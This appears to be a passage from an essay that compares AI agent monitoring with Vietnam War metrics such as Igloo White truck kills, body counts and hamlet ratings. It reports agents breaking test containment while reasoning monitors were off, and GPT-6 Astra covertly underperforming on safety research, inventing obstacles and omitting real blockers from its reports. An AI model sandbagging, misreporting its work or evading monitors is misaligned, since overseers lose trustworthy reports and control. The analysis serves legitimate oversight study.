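This is good evidence that the missing coverage mattered, but it is OpenAI's assessment of its own system, made after the event. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it learned to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved. OpenAI does not say whether the system in the comparison included those improvements. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would have handled behaviour nobody had seen before.

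The finding also concerns only the page. It does not show that staff would have stopped the agents in time, and an earlier alert about the same set of tests had not led them to do so. A page that quoted the agents' reasoning might have been more persuasive than one about network traffic, but there is no way to check.

### New rules for what to monitor

OpenAI changed its coverage rules after the incident but before it described the layered system in October. It now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra-class models, it requires them for every use with tools. Its long-term goal is to cover all work in which a model has access to tools.

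These rules apply based on what a model can do, whereas the March figure was based on the kind of work it was doing. The rules now cover a powerful agent whether a researcher is testing it or using it to write code. The requirement for training and tests still excludes weaker models, which is reasonable if the capability threshold is in the right place. That threshold will need checking as people find ways to get more out of weaker models.

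OpenAI now also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. If the responders to a severe alert can't confirm that it is false within 30 minutes of being paged, they should pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

Even with broader rules, a single company-wide percentage could hide another gap of this kind. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, while the coding monitor had examined tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. If 30 million coding sessions had 99.9 percent coverage and 30,000 test runs had none, overall coverage would still be 99.8 percent. A separate figure for the tests would be zero, but to calculate it the company would need an inventory of agent runs that does not depend on the monitors' records.

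### Whether anyone was falsely reassured

The reasoning monitors received nothing from these tests, and important knowledge did not reach the leaders who needed it. However, the incident does not show that a dashboard made anyone overconfident. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions a screen or coverage figure that reassured staff in May, June or July, and neither connects the 99.9 percent statement to any decision about the tests.

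The outside investigation doesn't settle the question because Wijk and colleagues concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier events in training and OpenAI's own investigation process, so the only account of who knew what is the company's own. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* also points out that the review focused on those days even though OpenAI's teams had seen signs of trouble as early as May.

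Staff may have had other reasons for letting the tests continue. They may have known that the reasoning monitors were off but trusted the sandbox, which OpenAI says it had tested and validated, to contain the agents. In that case, any overconfidence was in the containment, and they would have learned nothing new from a perfect display of monitoring coverage. They may also have been uneasy but reluctant to interrupt an important evaluation, which would be a problem of priorities.

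The messages that staff exchanged on 27 June and 5 July could help distinguish between these explanations. If a responder gave good monitoring coverage as a reason to carry on, that would be direct evidence of false reassurance. If the messages showed that everyone involved knew the monitors were off, the incident would be a case of known risk, and dashboards would have played little part in it.

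## Igloo White: counting destroyed trucks from sensors and pilots' reports

OpenAI has published little about how far its staff trusted their monitors before the break-in. The US Air Force left a much fuller record, including its own officers' doubts, of Igloo White, a monitoring system it ran in Laos from December 1967. The system used sensors to detect trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads and paths North Vietnam used to supply its forces in South Vietnam. American aircraft attacked the trucks, and the Air Force reported how many they had hit. By 1971, the number reported hit in a single year was well above the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam.

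### From a sensor to a strike

Laos was officially neutral, and the American government would not send regular ground troops there, so aircraft dropped sensors along the roads instead. Acoustic sensors carried microphones and either hung in the trees by parachute or stuck in the ground. Seismic sensors buried themselves on landing, leaving only an aerial disguised as a plant above ground, and picked up the vibration of passing vehicles. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* reports that aircraft dropped more than 20,000 sensors in Laos and that 80 percent worked after landing. The batteries ran down within weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping new sensors.

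The signals were too weak to reach a ground station, so aircraft circling above the trail relayed them to the Infiltration Surveillance Center, a large computer and analysis building at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand. An analyst who recognised a convoy in the data reported it to an airborne command post. The command post could send a forward air controller (a pilot who finds targets and directs other aircraft to them) and then call in an attack.

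In November 1969 the center added a faster method. *IGLOO WHITE, July 1968* (Caine, 1970) describes two officers at computer screens showing a map of the road. A "worm" moved along the map at the convoy's calculated speed, and the computer predicted when the trucks would reach certain points. The officers picked a point and a minute, and jets scattered small bombs over an area about 3,000 feet long. The jets bombed a whole zone because, as the general responsible for using the sensors told reporters in 1971, "we never actually 'see' the trucks" (*Igloo White*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004).

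### What the analyst saw

The analysts did not see trucks either. Gatlin, who watched them work in March 1968, reports in *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)* (1968) that a messenger dropped a new printout on each analyst's table every five minutes. Its columns, one for each sensor, showed how much of each minute the sensor had been active.

The analyst looked for sensors going off one after another along a road. If the second of two sensors 850 metres apart responded three minutes after the first, whatever had passed them was moving at 17 kilometres an hour. The length of each activation suggested the number of vehicles. In Gatlin's example, the analyst concluded from such a pattern that five trucks were heading north at that speed.

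Thunder, animals, gunfire and exploding bombs also set off the sensors, and some sensors went off for no reason. A blank column could mean an empty road, a badly placed sensor or a dead one. Of the 886 sensors that aircraft had dropped in the main truck-hunting area since December, 177 were still active on 23 March. Caine reports that several apparent lulls in 1968 turned out to be caused by American aircraft, which had drowned out the sensors while jamming enemy radar.

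Sound recordings helped, but they could also mislead because the sensors' radio channels picked up interference. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005) quotes a targeting officer who remembered voices on a tape that might have been those of North Vietnamese soldiers, ground crew at an air base in Thailand or the Saigon police.

Analysts rarely learned whether they were right. All the analysts Gatlin interviewed wanted more feedback from pilots. Without it, some became less willing to report a convoy, especially when many sensors were going off at once.

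The sensors also covered only a small part of the road network: 3.5 percent of the Laotian routes that vehicles could use, according to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, an Air Force account from late 1971. A few well-placed sensors could count most of the traffic on a road without covering its whole length, but they would miss trucks on any road the Air Force didn't know about.

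### Detected, attacked, destroyed

A small test in January 1970 shows how far apart the numbers of trucks detected, attacked and destroyed could be. For ten days, forward air controllers carried receivers that picked up two strings of sensors directly, and they used night-vision equipment to look for the trucks. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* gives the results:

| Stage | Number |
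|---|---|
| Sensor activations | 402 |
| Sequences that suggested moving trucks | 31 |
| Sequences that aircrew investigated | 15 |
| Trucks seen | 31 |
| Trucks attacked | 13 |
| Trucks reported destroyed | 11 |

The sensors supplied only the first two figures. The rest depended on what aircrew saw, and nobody could have calculated the 11 from the 402.

In normal operations far fewer detections led to an attack. Between December 1967 and 24 March 1968, by Gatlin's figures, the center reported 3,964 possible targets in the truck-hunting area. Pilots confirmed 446 of these and attacked 370. The low confirmation rate is a poor measure of the sensors' accuracy, because often nobody had looked. Of the 1,114 reports that went unconfirmed in January, 374 involved no visual contact. The other 740 had explanations such as bad weather, a lack of aircraft or an attack already under way nearby.

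The designers had hoped that sensors would also measure the results of attacks. One group would count the trucks entering a stretch of road, and another would count those leaving after the attack. But according to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, signals after a strike could come from the bombs, from burning ammunition or from people moving about. The center took such signals into account but never recorded them as confirmed damage, so the count of destroyed trucks had to come from another source.

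### What counted as a kill

That source was mainly the aircrews and forward air controllers and, to a lesser extent, aerial photographs. In an interview that Nalty quotes, Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, said a truck did not count as a kill "if the thing didn't blow or burn".

The rule excluded trucks that merely stopped, but it used fire as a proxy for destruction, which could produce errors in both directions. From the air at night, burning cargo beside a truck could look much like a burning truck, while a truck with a ruined engine and no fire would not count. The rule also left much of the judging to the crews who had fired on the trucks.

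During the 1970–71 season the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, tried to check the results of its most effective aircraft for attacking trucks, the AC-130 gunships. These were slow aircraft with heavy guns, infrared sensors and low-light television cameras. Specialists examined videotapes that crews made of their attacks. According to Nalty, they could verify no more than half of the reported hits, and a truck that had been hit was not necessarily destroyed. Fires and explosions had blinded the cameras, so a flash that satisfied the scoring rule could also hide what had happened to the truck.

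Friendly patrols could not walk the trail to count wrecks, and photographs of wrecks did not show who had destroyed the trucks. On the night of 11 January 1970, crews directed by the center's new method made 23 attacks and reported four fires and one silenced anti-aircraft gun. Caine writes that later photographs showed 19 destroyed trucks, but nothing linked them to those attacks. The crews may have done much more damage than they reported. By then, nobody had observed the results of 64 percent of such strikes.

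Analysts then used the truck count to estimate how much cargo had been lost. In the first season they assumed a loss of 2.09 tons for each truck destroyed and 0.52 tons for each truck damaged. The claims for 1968–69 were 4,356 trucks destroyed and 1,653 damaged, so the estimated loss was about 9,960 tons (4,356 × 2.09 + 1,653 × 0.52). They added estimates for fires and explosions at supply dumps and subtracted the total from the cargo they believed had entered Laos. The headquarters used a similar chain of assumptions to estimate enemy deaths, a figure related to the body count, but later stopped doing so.

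### Working through 1970–71

| Dry season | Trucks claimed | Estimate of trucks operating | Claims per operating truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,009 destroyed or damaged | About 1,300 in Laos | 4.6 |
| 1969–70 | About 10,000 destroyed or damaged | | |
| 1970–71 | 20,926 destroyed or damaged | About 3,375 in southern Laos | 6.2 |

The first and last claims come from Nalty, who also gives the estimate of 3,375 trucks. Caine gives the earlier fleet estimate, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the rounded claim for 1969–70. The figures have not become more reliable by being repeated. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) cites a later book for the claim that 25,000 trucks were destroyed in 1970–71 and many more damaged.

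A ratio of 6.2 is possible, because mechanics could repair a damaged truck in time for another crew to hit it, and new trucks could replace the destroyed ones. However, an officer at the regional air control center recalled that claims of destroyed trucks in early 1971 approached 10,000, with a similar number damaged. If 10,000 was right, North Vietnam lost its whole operating fleet about three times in one season. It would have needed roughly 55 new trucks a day for six months to keep the fleet the same size. Yet the sensors detected slightly more southbound traffic in late March than in early February.

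The estimate of 3,375 came from the center that ran the sensors, so it was not an independent check. The embassy's estimate was more independent. In April 1971, Senate staff reported that the Air Force's total for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. They added that most American officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent.

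Applied to the 1970–71 total, the adjustments give very different answers:

| Treatment of the claim | Trucks destroyed or damaged |
|---|---|
| Accept it in full | 20,926 |
| Take off 30 percent | About 14,650 |
| Keep half, as if the best result from the gunship tapes held for every aircraft | About 10,460 |
| Take off 75 percent | About 5,230 |

The highest figure is four times the lowest, and none of them is a verified count. The tapes show only how much the specialists could confirm, and what they could not confirm was not necessarily false. The magazine calls the 75 percent discount arbitrary, and any flat discount reduces the claims of careful and careless crews by the same proportion. A better correction would have needed attacks on trucks that someone could inspect afterwards.

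Small errors in the claimed losses also had a large effect on the figure that mattered most, the amount of supplies that got through. For 1970–71 the Seventh Air Force initially reported that 60,158 tons had entered Laos and that all but 11.7 percent had been destroyed or used up on the way, which left about 7,040 tons for South Vietnam. If a tenth of the 53,120 tons counted as lost had actually got through, the total reaching South Vietnam would have been about 12,350 tons, or 75 percent more. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later estimated that about a quarter of the supplies reached the troops, which would be roughly 15,000 tons.

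### The doubters and the decisions

Momyer also said that the claims had at times been double the total truck inventory. He was speaking in hindsight, but others doubted the claims during the campaign. A special operations unit commander complained that forward air controllers were "telling commanders what they want to hear". The officer who recalled the 10,000 kills called such numbers "highly suspect", but Fairbrother was certain that every truck his crews claimed had been destroyed.

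The CIA objected to the whole method, calling it a "numbers game", and argued that the only useful test was what the enemy could do in South Vietnam. If North Vietnamese forces still had enough supplies to choose when to fight, the bombing was at most an inconvenience, however many trucks burned.

These disagreements reached the White House in 1969, when Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked officials how well the bombing was working. The CIA, the State Department and the office of the Secretary of Defense were pessimistic, partly because they thought the enemy in South Vietnam needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day. The military commands were more hopeful, and Kissinger accepted their view, which also suited the administration's plan to bring American troops home while air power protected South Vietnam. In Nalty's account, there was no room for real debate because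 that plan depended on the bombing.

The Seventh Air Force's videotapes show that it responded to doubts, but it still reported its count of 20,926 trucks. Defense Department reviewers could establish only that the bombing had destroyed some supplies and delayed others. They could not determine how much or how this affected the enemy, but they recommended continuing the bombing. Plans for the 1971–72 season called for more sensors, and for the surveillance center to direct strikes again and follow each one through to a damage assessment. Following up on strikes addressed the real weakness, because more sensors would find more trucks but would not show what happened to them after an attack.

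### What the system did well

The evidence that the sensors themselves worked is fairly strong. A Seventh Air Force study in November 1969 compared the analysts' truck counts with what forward air controllers saw. Caine reports that the two were very close, although analysts slightly overcounted large convoys. In a 1971 test of a new sensor that detected the ignition of petrol engines, about 80 percent of its activations matched sequences from the older sensors nearby. The two types of sensor responded to different signals, so their agreement is good evidence that trucks were there. The comparison with pilots is weaker evidence about the many reports that no pilot checked.

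The Air Force historian Eduard Mark offered a partial defense of the kill claims. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He took this as a reason not to dismiss the claims outright, though not as proof. The comparison is a useful check because the import figures did not come from the pilots. But some of the imported trucks must have replaced worn-out ones, and others may have enlarged the fleet, which the Air Force's own estimates suggest was growing.

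The campaign also tied up North Vietnamese labor and resources, which a truck count would not measure. Rosenau writes that about 100,000 people worked on the trail at any one time, including engineers, guards and anti-aircraft crews, and that defending it took resources away from the war in the South. Many of the drivers and porters would have been there without the bombing, so the campaign accounts for only part of that effort. Rosenau cites one estimate that the sensor network cost the United States about $1.7 billion between 1966 and 1971.

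Momyer cited the absence of a major offensive in the spring of 1971 as conclusive proof of success. The Defense Department reviewers thought North Vietnam might instead be saving its strength until the Americans had left. North Vietnam invaded the South in the spring of 1972. Some of its tanks had come all the way down the trail undetected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Popular accounts often say that the North Vietnamese fooled the sensors. The magazine mentions animals driven along the trail and buckets of urine hung in trees to set off sensors that detected human scent. Rosenau adds recorded truck noises and burning rags soaked in petrol, which made pilots think they had hit something. The magazine gives no source for its stories, and Rosenau takes his from later books. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* summarises wartime interrogations that instead describe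 soldiers burning the sensors, stabbing them with bayonets or turning them upside down with the aerial in the ground. The men questioned had travelled on foot and did not work with the truck units, so they might not have known about decoys. The decoy stories are unproven, though burning rags would have worked well against a rule that counted fires.

### How good detection supported a weak estimate

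After the 1968–69 season, the Seventh Air Force asked aircrew and staff officers what they thought of the sensors. Of the 159 who replied, 35 percent rated the resulting intelligence as entirely accurate, and only 4 percent said the analysts had been wrong as much as half the time. The survey was favourable about finding trucks but did not measure whether they had been destroyed. Many of the claims also did not rely on sensor data, and the gunships mostly found their own targets. Caine reports that sensor data had contributed to about 25 percent of the trucks destroyed or damaged that season.

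The calculation of supplies nevertheless combined the two kinds of evidence. Estimates of the traffic entering Laos drew on sensors that often worked well, while estimates of the losses depended heavily on fires that crews had glimpsed at night. Subtracting the losses from the traffic produced a single percentage, given to one decimal place, which did not show how much weaker the loss estimates were. Precise detection could therefore make a separate and much poorer estimate of the bombing's effect seem credible. It is less clear how many people the percentage persuaded. Some officers close to the campaign discounted the totals heavily, and Kissinger had political reasons to prefer the hopeful view.

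An AI dashboard can have the same weakness. Suppose it shows that a company's controls blocked 1,312 agent actions last month. That count can be exact, because the software logs each command it refuses, but it doesn't measure how much harm the company avoided. One agent may have tried the same command 400 times, just as one truck could appear in several claims. Other blocked commands may have been harmless, and an agent that was refused a file may have got it another way. To estimate the harm avoided, engineers could run a random sample of the blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system to see what damage they would have done, and check whether the agents reached the same goal some other way. Without such a check, the label should read "actions blocked", not "incidents prevented".

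## Body counts: figures supplied by the people being judged

The truck claims in Laos relied heavily on reports from the crews who did the shooting. In South Vietnam, infantry units likewise counted the enemy soldiers they had killed, and senior officers used these "body counts" to judge the units and their commanders.

General William Westmoreland took over the American military command in Saigon, known as MACV, in June 1964. The war had few front lines, so his staff could not measure progress by ground taken. Westmoreland planned to kill enemy troops faster than the enemy could replace them, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, pressed him on when that "crossover point" would come. To answer, MACV had to know the enemy's losses and strength.

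### From a firefight to Washington

In 1966, MACV's written rule allowed a unit to report only bodies that someone had counted, not probable kills. The dead had to be men of fighting age or other people known to have carried arms, so a 30-year-old farmer qualified whether or not he had ever held a weapon. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) quotes a Marine lieutenant's version of the rule: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC", meaning Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South.

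Soldiers rarely marked the bodies, so a second unit crossing the same ground could count them again. When an artillery strike left no whole bodies, officers sometimes counted canteens or guessed. A cavalry troop commander said such estimates were made "by guess and by golly".

Headquarters wanted the number quickly. One officer recalled that higher staffs asked for the body count before they asked whether his unit needed more ammunition. Moïse's *The War in Numbers* quotes Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq. When Schwarzkopf told callers he didn't know the count, they told him to make one up. Eventually he would say something like 250 so they would stop asking.

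The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest between its platoons called "Best of the Pack". A platoon earned ten points for each "possible body count", 100 for each captured crew-served weapon, and 200 for each tactical radio. It lost 500 points for each of its soldiers killed in action, so it needed 50 possible body counts to offset one death. The division was therefore rewarding the kind of doubtful kills that MACV had told units not to report.

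After a battle at Lo Khe in March 1966, the 1st Infantry Division reported 199 enemy dead and, separately, an estimated 300 more from the air. Higher in the chain of command, according to Daddis, MACV's system accepted estimates as reported, and few people asked which deaths were estimates and which were bodies soldiers had counted.

The number could also grow as it moved up the chain of command. When a nine-day siege of a Special Forces camp at Pleiku ended in late 1965, MACV's chief of staff demanded a count for a briefing, although the defenders had not yet been outside the wire. By the time their commander reported 40 enemy casualties, officials in Saigon had already announced about 200.

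MACV then made its own addition. Moïse reports that for every 100 known dead it assumed another 28 had died of their wounds elsewhere or were permanently disabled, and by 1967 it had raised this to 35. A made-up example shows how these steps combine:

| Step | What happens | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, after the fight | Counts 12 bodies, two of them farmers | 12 |
| Company A, by radio | Adds a guess of eight for an artillery strike | 20 |
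| Company B, next morning | Counts five of the same 12 bodies | 5 |
| Battalion | Adds the two companies' reports | 25 |
| Division | Adds the 25 to its other battalions' figures | 25, within a larger total |
| Saigon | Adds 35 percent for deaths from wounds and disabled men | 34, within a larger total |

Company A's commander knew that eight of the 20 were a guess. An honest report would have given ten to 18 enemy dead, plus any that the enemy had carried away. But each headquarters reported a single number to the one above it, not a range. MACV reported in its evaluation for March 1966 that the number of Viet Cong killed had risen by 17 percent. Nobody in Washington could have told from that percentage how many of the dead an American had seen.

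### How far out the totals were

Analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office made their own estimates of enemy combat deaths. Daddis reports that these were 29 percent below MACV's count for 1966 and 34 percent below it for 1967. If the analysts were right, MACV's count was about 41 percent too high in 1966 and 52 percent too high in 1967. They could not establish how much of the difference came from double counting, false reports or dead civilians, but they saw why nobody corrected it. A commander faced no penalty for claiming too many kills, but a low claim could lead to sharp questions about his own casualties.

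Some historians think the overall error was smaller. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that the totals were probably off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, given what is now known about North Vietnamese losses. In this account, the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful than in small patrols. Moïse also doubts that the totals were badly inflated, but for nearly the opposite reason. Troops could seldom inspect an area after a bombardment, the enemy often carried off its dead, and many more died of disease. Moïse thinks these uncounted deaths roughly offset the false ones that officers reported.

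Moïse is discussing losses from all causes, while the Pentagon analysts were estimating deaths in action, so their views conflict less than they seem to. But if Moïse is right, the total was accurate largely by luck and would not have helped in comparing divisions. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and recovered 748 weapons, or about one weapon for every 15 bodies. Survivors may have carried off some rifles, but the ratio suggests that many of the dead were unarmed. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, was enthusiastic about body counts and later received a promotion and a larger command.

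Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of progress. The Systems Analysis office found that the enemy lost large numbers of men only when it chose to stand and fight, so it could keep its losses bearable. After Operation Attleboro in late 1966, in which American units reported 1,016 casualties in one Viet Cong division, the survivors withdrew towards Cambodia and returned after the Americans left.

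### What the generals said afterwards

The obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts a conversation that Kinnard, who served two tours in Vietnam, overheard between a colonel and a senior general. The colonel said the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

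Army officers usually held a field command for six or 12 months, much less time than it took to win over a village. A high body count was one of the few results they could show before they went home. The count could influence even officers whose superiors did not press them about it. Colonel Donald Siebert, whose brigade had low counts, began to wonder whether his tactics were too cautious. He reviewed his operations and decided they were sound, because his battalions were protecting the area and the enemy was avoiding them.

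In 1974 Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, surveyed Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Jones, who reviewed the resulting book for the US Army War College in 2026, reports that Kinnard sent 60 questions to 173 generals and promised them anonymity. About 64 percent replied, or roughly 111 people. Of these, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with American ones, a "misleading device to estimate progress".

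Kinnard later told the *Washington Post* that 61 percent had said "grossly exaggerated", but the questionnaire used the weaker phrase "often inflated", which doesn't specify how often or by how much. The written comments were harsher. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general who wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" from command.

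This is good evidence that distrust was widespread at the top of the Army. It is weaker evidence of what the generals believed during the war, because American involvement had ended badly by 1974 and they had good reason to distance themselves from the war's best-known statistic. More than a third of the generals Kinnard asked did not reply.

### Grading 12,000 hamlets

MACV also wanted to know who controlled the countryside. At McNamara's request, the CIA designed the Hamlet Evaluation System, which went into use in January 1967. More than 250 American advisers, one per district, each rated an average of 37 hamlets a month.

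An adviser graded each hamlet from A (best) to E on 18 items covering security, such as Viet Cong military activity, and development, such as schools and health care. A computer in Saigon combined the 18 grades into one. An overall A meant that the government had driven out the Viet Cong and was providing services, while a D meant that the Viet Cong had a strong presence at night. Hamlets under open Viet Cong control went into a separate category, VC. MACV then totaled the hamlets and residents in each category.

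| Date | Hamlets rated | Rated A, B or C | Share of rated hamlets | Share if none of the unrated were secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 11,830 | 4,700 | 40% | |
| January 1968 | 11,846 | 5,331 | 45% | 42% |
| May 1968 | 11,563 | 4,679 | 40% | 37% |
| January 1969 | 11,347 | 6,851 | 60% | 53% |
| Early 1970 | 11,340 | 9,174 | 81% | |

The counts come from Moïse, who treats grades A to C as reasonable government control. The last column allows for hamlets that the reports listed as "Other", most of which were probably unrated. There were 1,668 of them in January 1969, enough to move the result by seven or eight points. The result also depends on whether one counts hamlets or people. In January 1967, hamlets rated A to C made up 40 percent of the hamlets but held 55 percent of the people.

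Nobody rated a community unless the government recognised it as a hamlet. The government might not recognise one that the Viet Cong controlled so fully that it had no government administration. In the months after the first report, the Americans found hundreds of hamlets that were not on the government's lists. The worst places were therefore among the most likely to be missing from the denominator.

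The advisers had reasons to rate hamlets generously. Few spoke Vietnamese, so they relied on interpreters and on local officials who might expect the Viet Cong to outlast the Americans. Their superiors also preferred good news. Daddis describes a first lieutenant who lowered his hamlets' security grades after the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby. Several colonels summoned him to explain. Another adviser who had reported a decline said afterwards that "it may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet".

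RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 percent of the variation that the items had in common. The form thus seems to have measured two fairly distinct things, as its designers intended. This suggests that the grades were consistent but not that they were accurate, because an adviser who graded everything too generously would produce much the same pattern. A test of reliability would have a second adviser grade the same hamlets without seeing the first adviser's grades.

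The grades did respond to events. Between January and May 1968, during the communists' nationwide Tet Offensive and the fighting that followed, the number of hamlets rated A to C fell by about 650. Moïse thinks the system was probably more realistic than either the body count or MACV's figures for enemy strength. In Kinnard's survey, 75 percent of the generals said the system had weaknesses but was about as good as anyone could devise.

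### The soldiers who left the total

MACV's estimate of enemy strength had four parts: regular combat troops, support troops, irregulars (guerrillas and part-time village militias) and political workers. Analysts studied the regular troops closely and the other three hardly at all. The figure for political workers was 39,175 in January 1966 and still 39,175 in September 1967.

By early 1967 MACV's own intelligence staff knew that the figures for the neglected categories were much too low. In May their chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to double the figure for the political category and raise those for guerrillas and militias by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change. According to Moïse, he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react.

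The CIA had been waiting for McChristian to correct the figures, and that summer it pressed for higher ones at a series of conferences. The official total was then 297,000. MACV's analysts had orders to keep it low, but even the lowest figures they could argue for added up to well over 400,000. McChristian's successor, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total higher than the one the press already had. Westmoreland and his deputy, Creighton Abrams, proposed leaving the militias out of the count.

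MACV did so in October, and also left out the political workers. The total fell from 295,840 to 235,852, although the figures for guerrillas and support troops had gone up. Someone comparing the two months without reading the definitions would have thought the enemy had lost about 60,000 people.

The command feared headlines, but its better argument was that officials had never agreed on whether part-time militiamen and political workers belonged in a count of fighting strength. A total that combines villagers who stood guard at night with trained infantrymen is indeed odd. Davidson also said he was convinced that the enemy was getting weaker. These are reasons to list the groups separately, with an estimate for each, but they do not explain why the new total had to stay below the old one.

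The change also meant that the figures could no longer serve their purpose, which was to calculate when the enemy would run out of soldiers. Units could include dead militiamen in their body counts because they were men of fighting age, but the estimate of enemy strength no longer included militiamen. Subtracting the body count from that estimate could therefore remove men who weren't in it.

Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, later accused MACV of falsifying the estimates to show progress. Westmoreland rejected such accusations, and in 1982 he sued CBS for libel over a documentary that he said implied he had conspired to distort intelligence. Whatever his intentions, the preference for low numbers spread to the categories that remained. MACV's figure for North Vietnamese regular units in the South on 31 January 1968, as the Tet Offensive began, was 55,744. By July its analysts had raised that figure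 to 93,501.

### Who believed the numbers

MACV collected far more than body counts, and Daddis, an Army officer and historian, rejects the familiar story that generals counted nothing else. One 1967 progress briefing for Westmoreland had 65 charts, and the hamlet system alone generated an average of 90,000 pages a month. According to Daddis, the Army had no agreed strategy to measure progress against, and its staff gathered data without working out what it meant. The officer who gave those briefings remembered no senior general showing more interest in one indicator than in another.

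Many officers distrusted the figures at the time. Victor Krulak, who commanded Marine forces in the Pacific, told McNamara that the number of Viet Cong killed could be "a dubious index of success". Westmoreland changed neither the system for reporting enemy losses nor the hamlet system, though he had doubts about both. He questioned his staff's data on enemy losses in 1966, and after a briefing on the hamlet system in May 1967 he wrote in his journal that reports had again been distorted "on the optimistic side".

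One explanation is that the numbers were useful even to people who didn't believe them. They helped officers win promotion and gave the command something to show the press. In September 1967 President Johnson ordered MACV and the embassy to "search urgently for occasions to present sound evidence of progress". In October 1963 McNamara had been furious when the State Department used his kind of statistics to argue that the war was going badly, and had asked the Secretary of State to make sure it never happened again.

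Some officers were also genuinely overconfident. In August 1966 MACV estimated that the enemy had 52,000 more troops than in January, yet its intelligence chief still concluded that attrition would bring decisive results by the middle of 1967. His optimism can hardly have come from the strength figures, which showed the enemy growing. Daddis thinks that commanders under pressure to report progress believed what they wanted to hear and picked the statistics that agreed. If he is right, the reports mainly reinforced confidence the commanders already had.

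### When the agent writes the report

An AI dashboard has the same weakness wherever its data comes from agents' reports on their own work. A tally of those reports would have counted the billing agent's run as a success. Other displays may rely on the agent to report which steps it has finished or what obstacles it met.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) shows how misleading those accounts can be. After staff saw the model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the first description and 16 percent under the second. It did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no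 gap.

OpenAI could measure the gap because it graded the work itself. A manager with only the agent's reports would have read about a difficult project with many obstacles, some of which did not exist.

Real obstacles can also go unreported. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a model and its successor each meet such an obstacle in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the first mentions 60 of them while the successor mentions 40. A chart of reported obstacles will show a one-third drop, which looks like an improvement even though the successor met just as many obstacles and reported fewer of them.

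Added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests that some of the problem is what the agent has been told to report. But a company that learns about omissions only from the agent can't tell how many remain. OpenAI has also begun to check more than an agent's final report. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of the model's actions throughout a task.

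### An agent is not an officer

The Army's officers wanted promotion and feared losing their commands. An agent has no career, and the nearest equivalent is its training, in which developers reward some behaviours and not others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. This resembles an officer thinking about his next evaluation, but the resemblance doesn't show that the officers' and agents' false reports have the same cause.

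The safety research case is probably different. Officers' claims rose, but GPT-6 Astra's results fell, and the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, whereas the Army knew which promotion rules it could change.

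Errors may also be more uniform across AI reports than they were across commanders' reports. One of Kinnard's generals wrote that he never believed a certain division commander's reports, so a superior could learn whom to discount. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and if that model tends not to mention missing files, most of the reports could share the fault. Comparing them would then reveal very little.

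The company has one big advantage over MACV, which could not refight the battle of Lo Khe with an independent observer counting the dead. An engineer can give the same model the same coding task a hundred times, change one sentence in the instructions, and grade the results without reading the model's account of them.

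## What an absence of alerts proves

On most nights nobody repeats an agent's tasks and grades the results. An engineer who sees no alerts on the dashboard in the morning therefore has to judge whether the agents did nothing harmful or did something harmful that the monitors missed. The absence of alerts is good evidence that nothing harmful happened only if harmful behavior would probably have triggered an alert.

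### How many harmful runs lead to an alert

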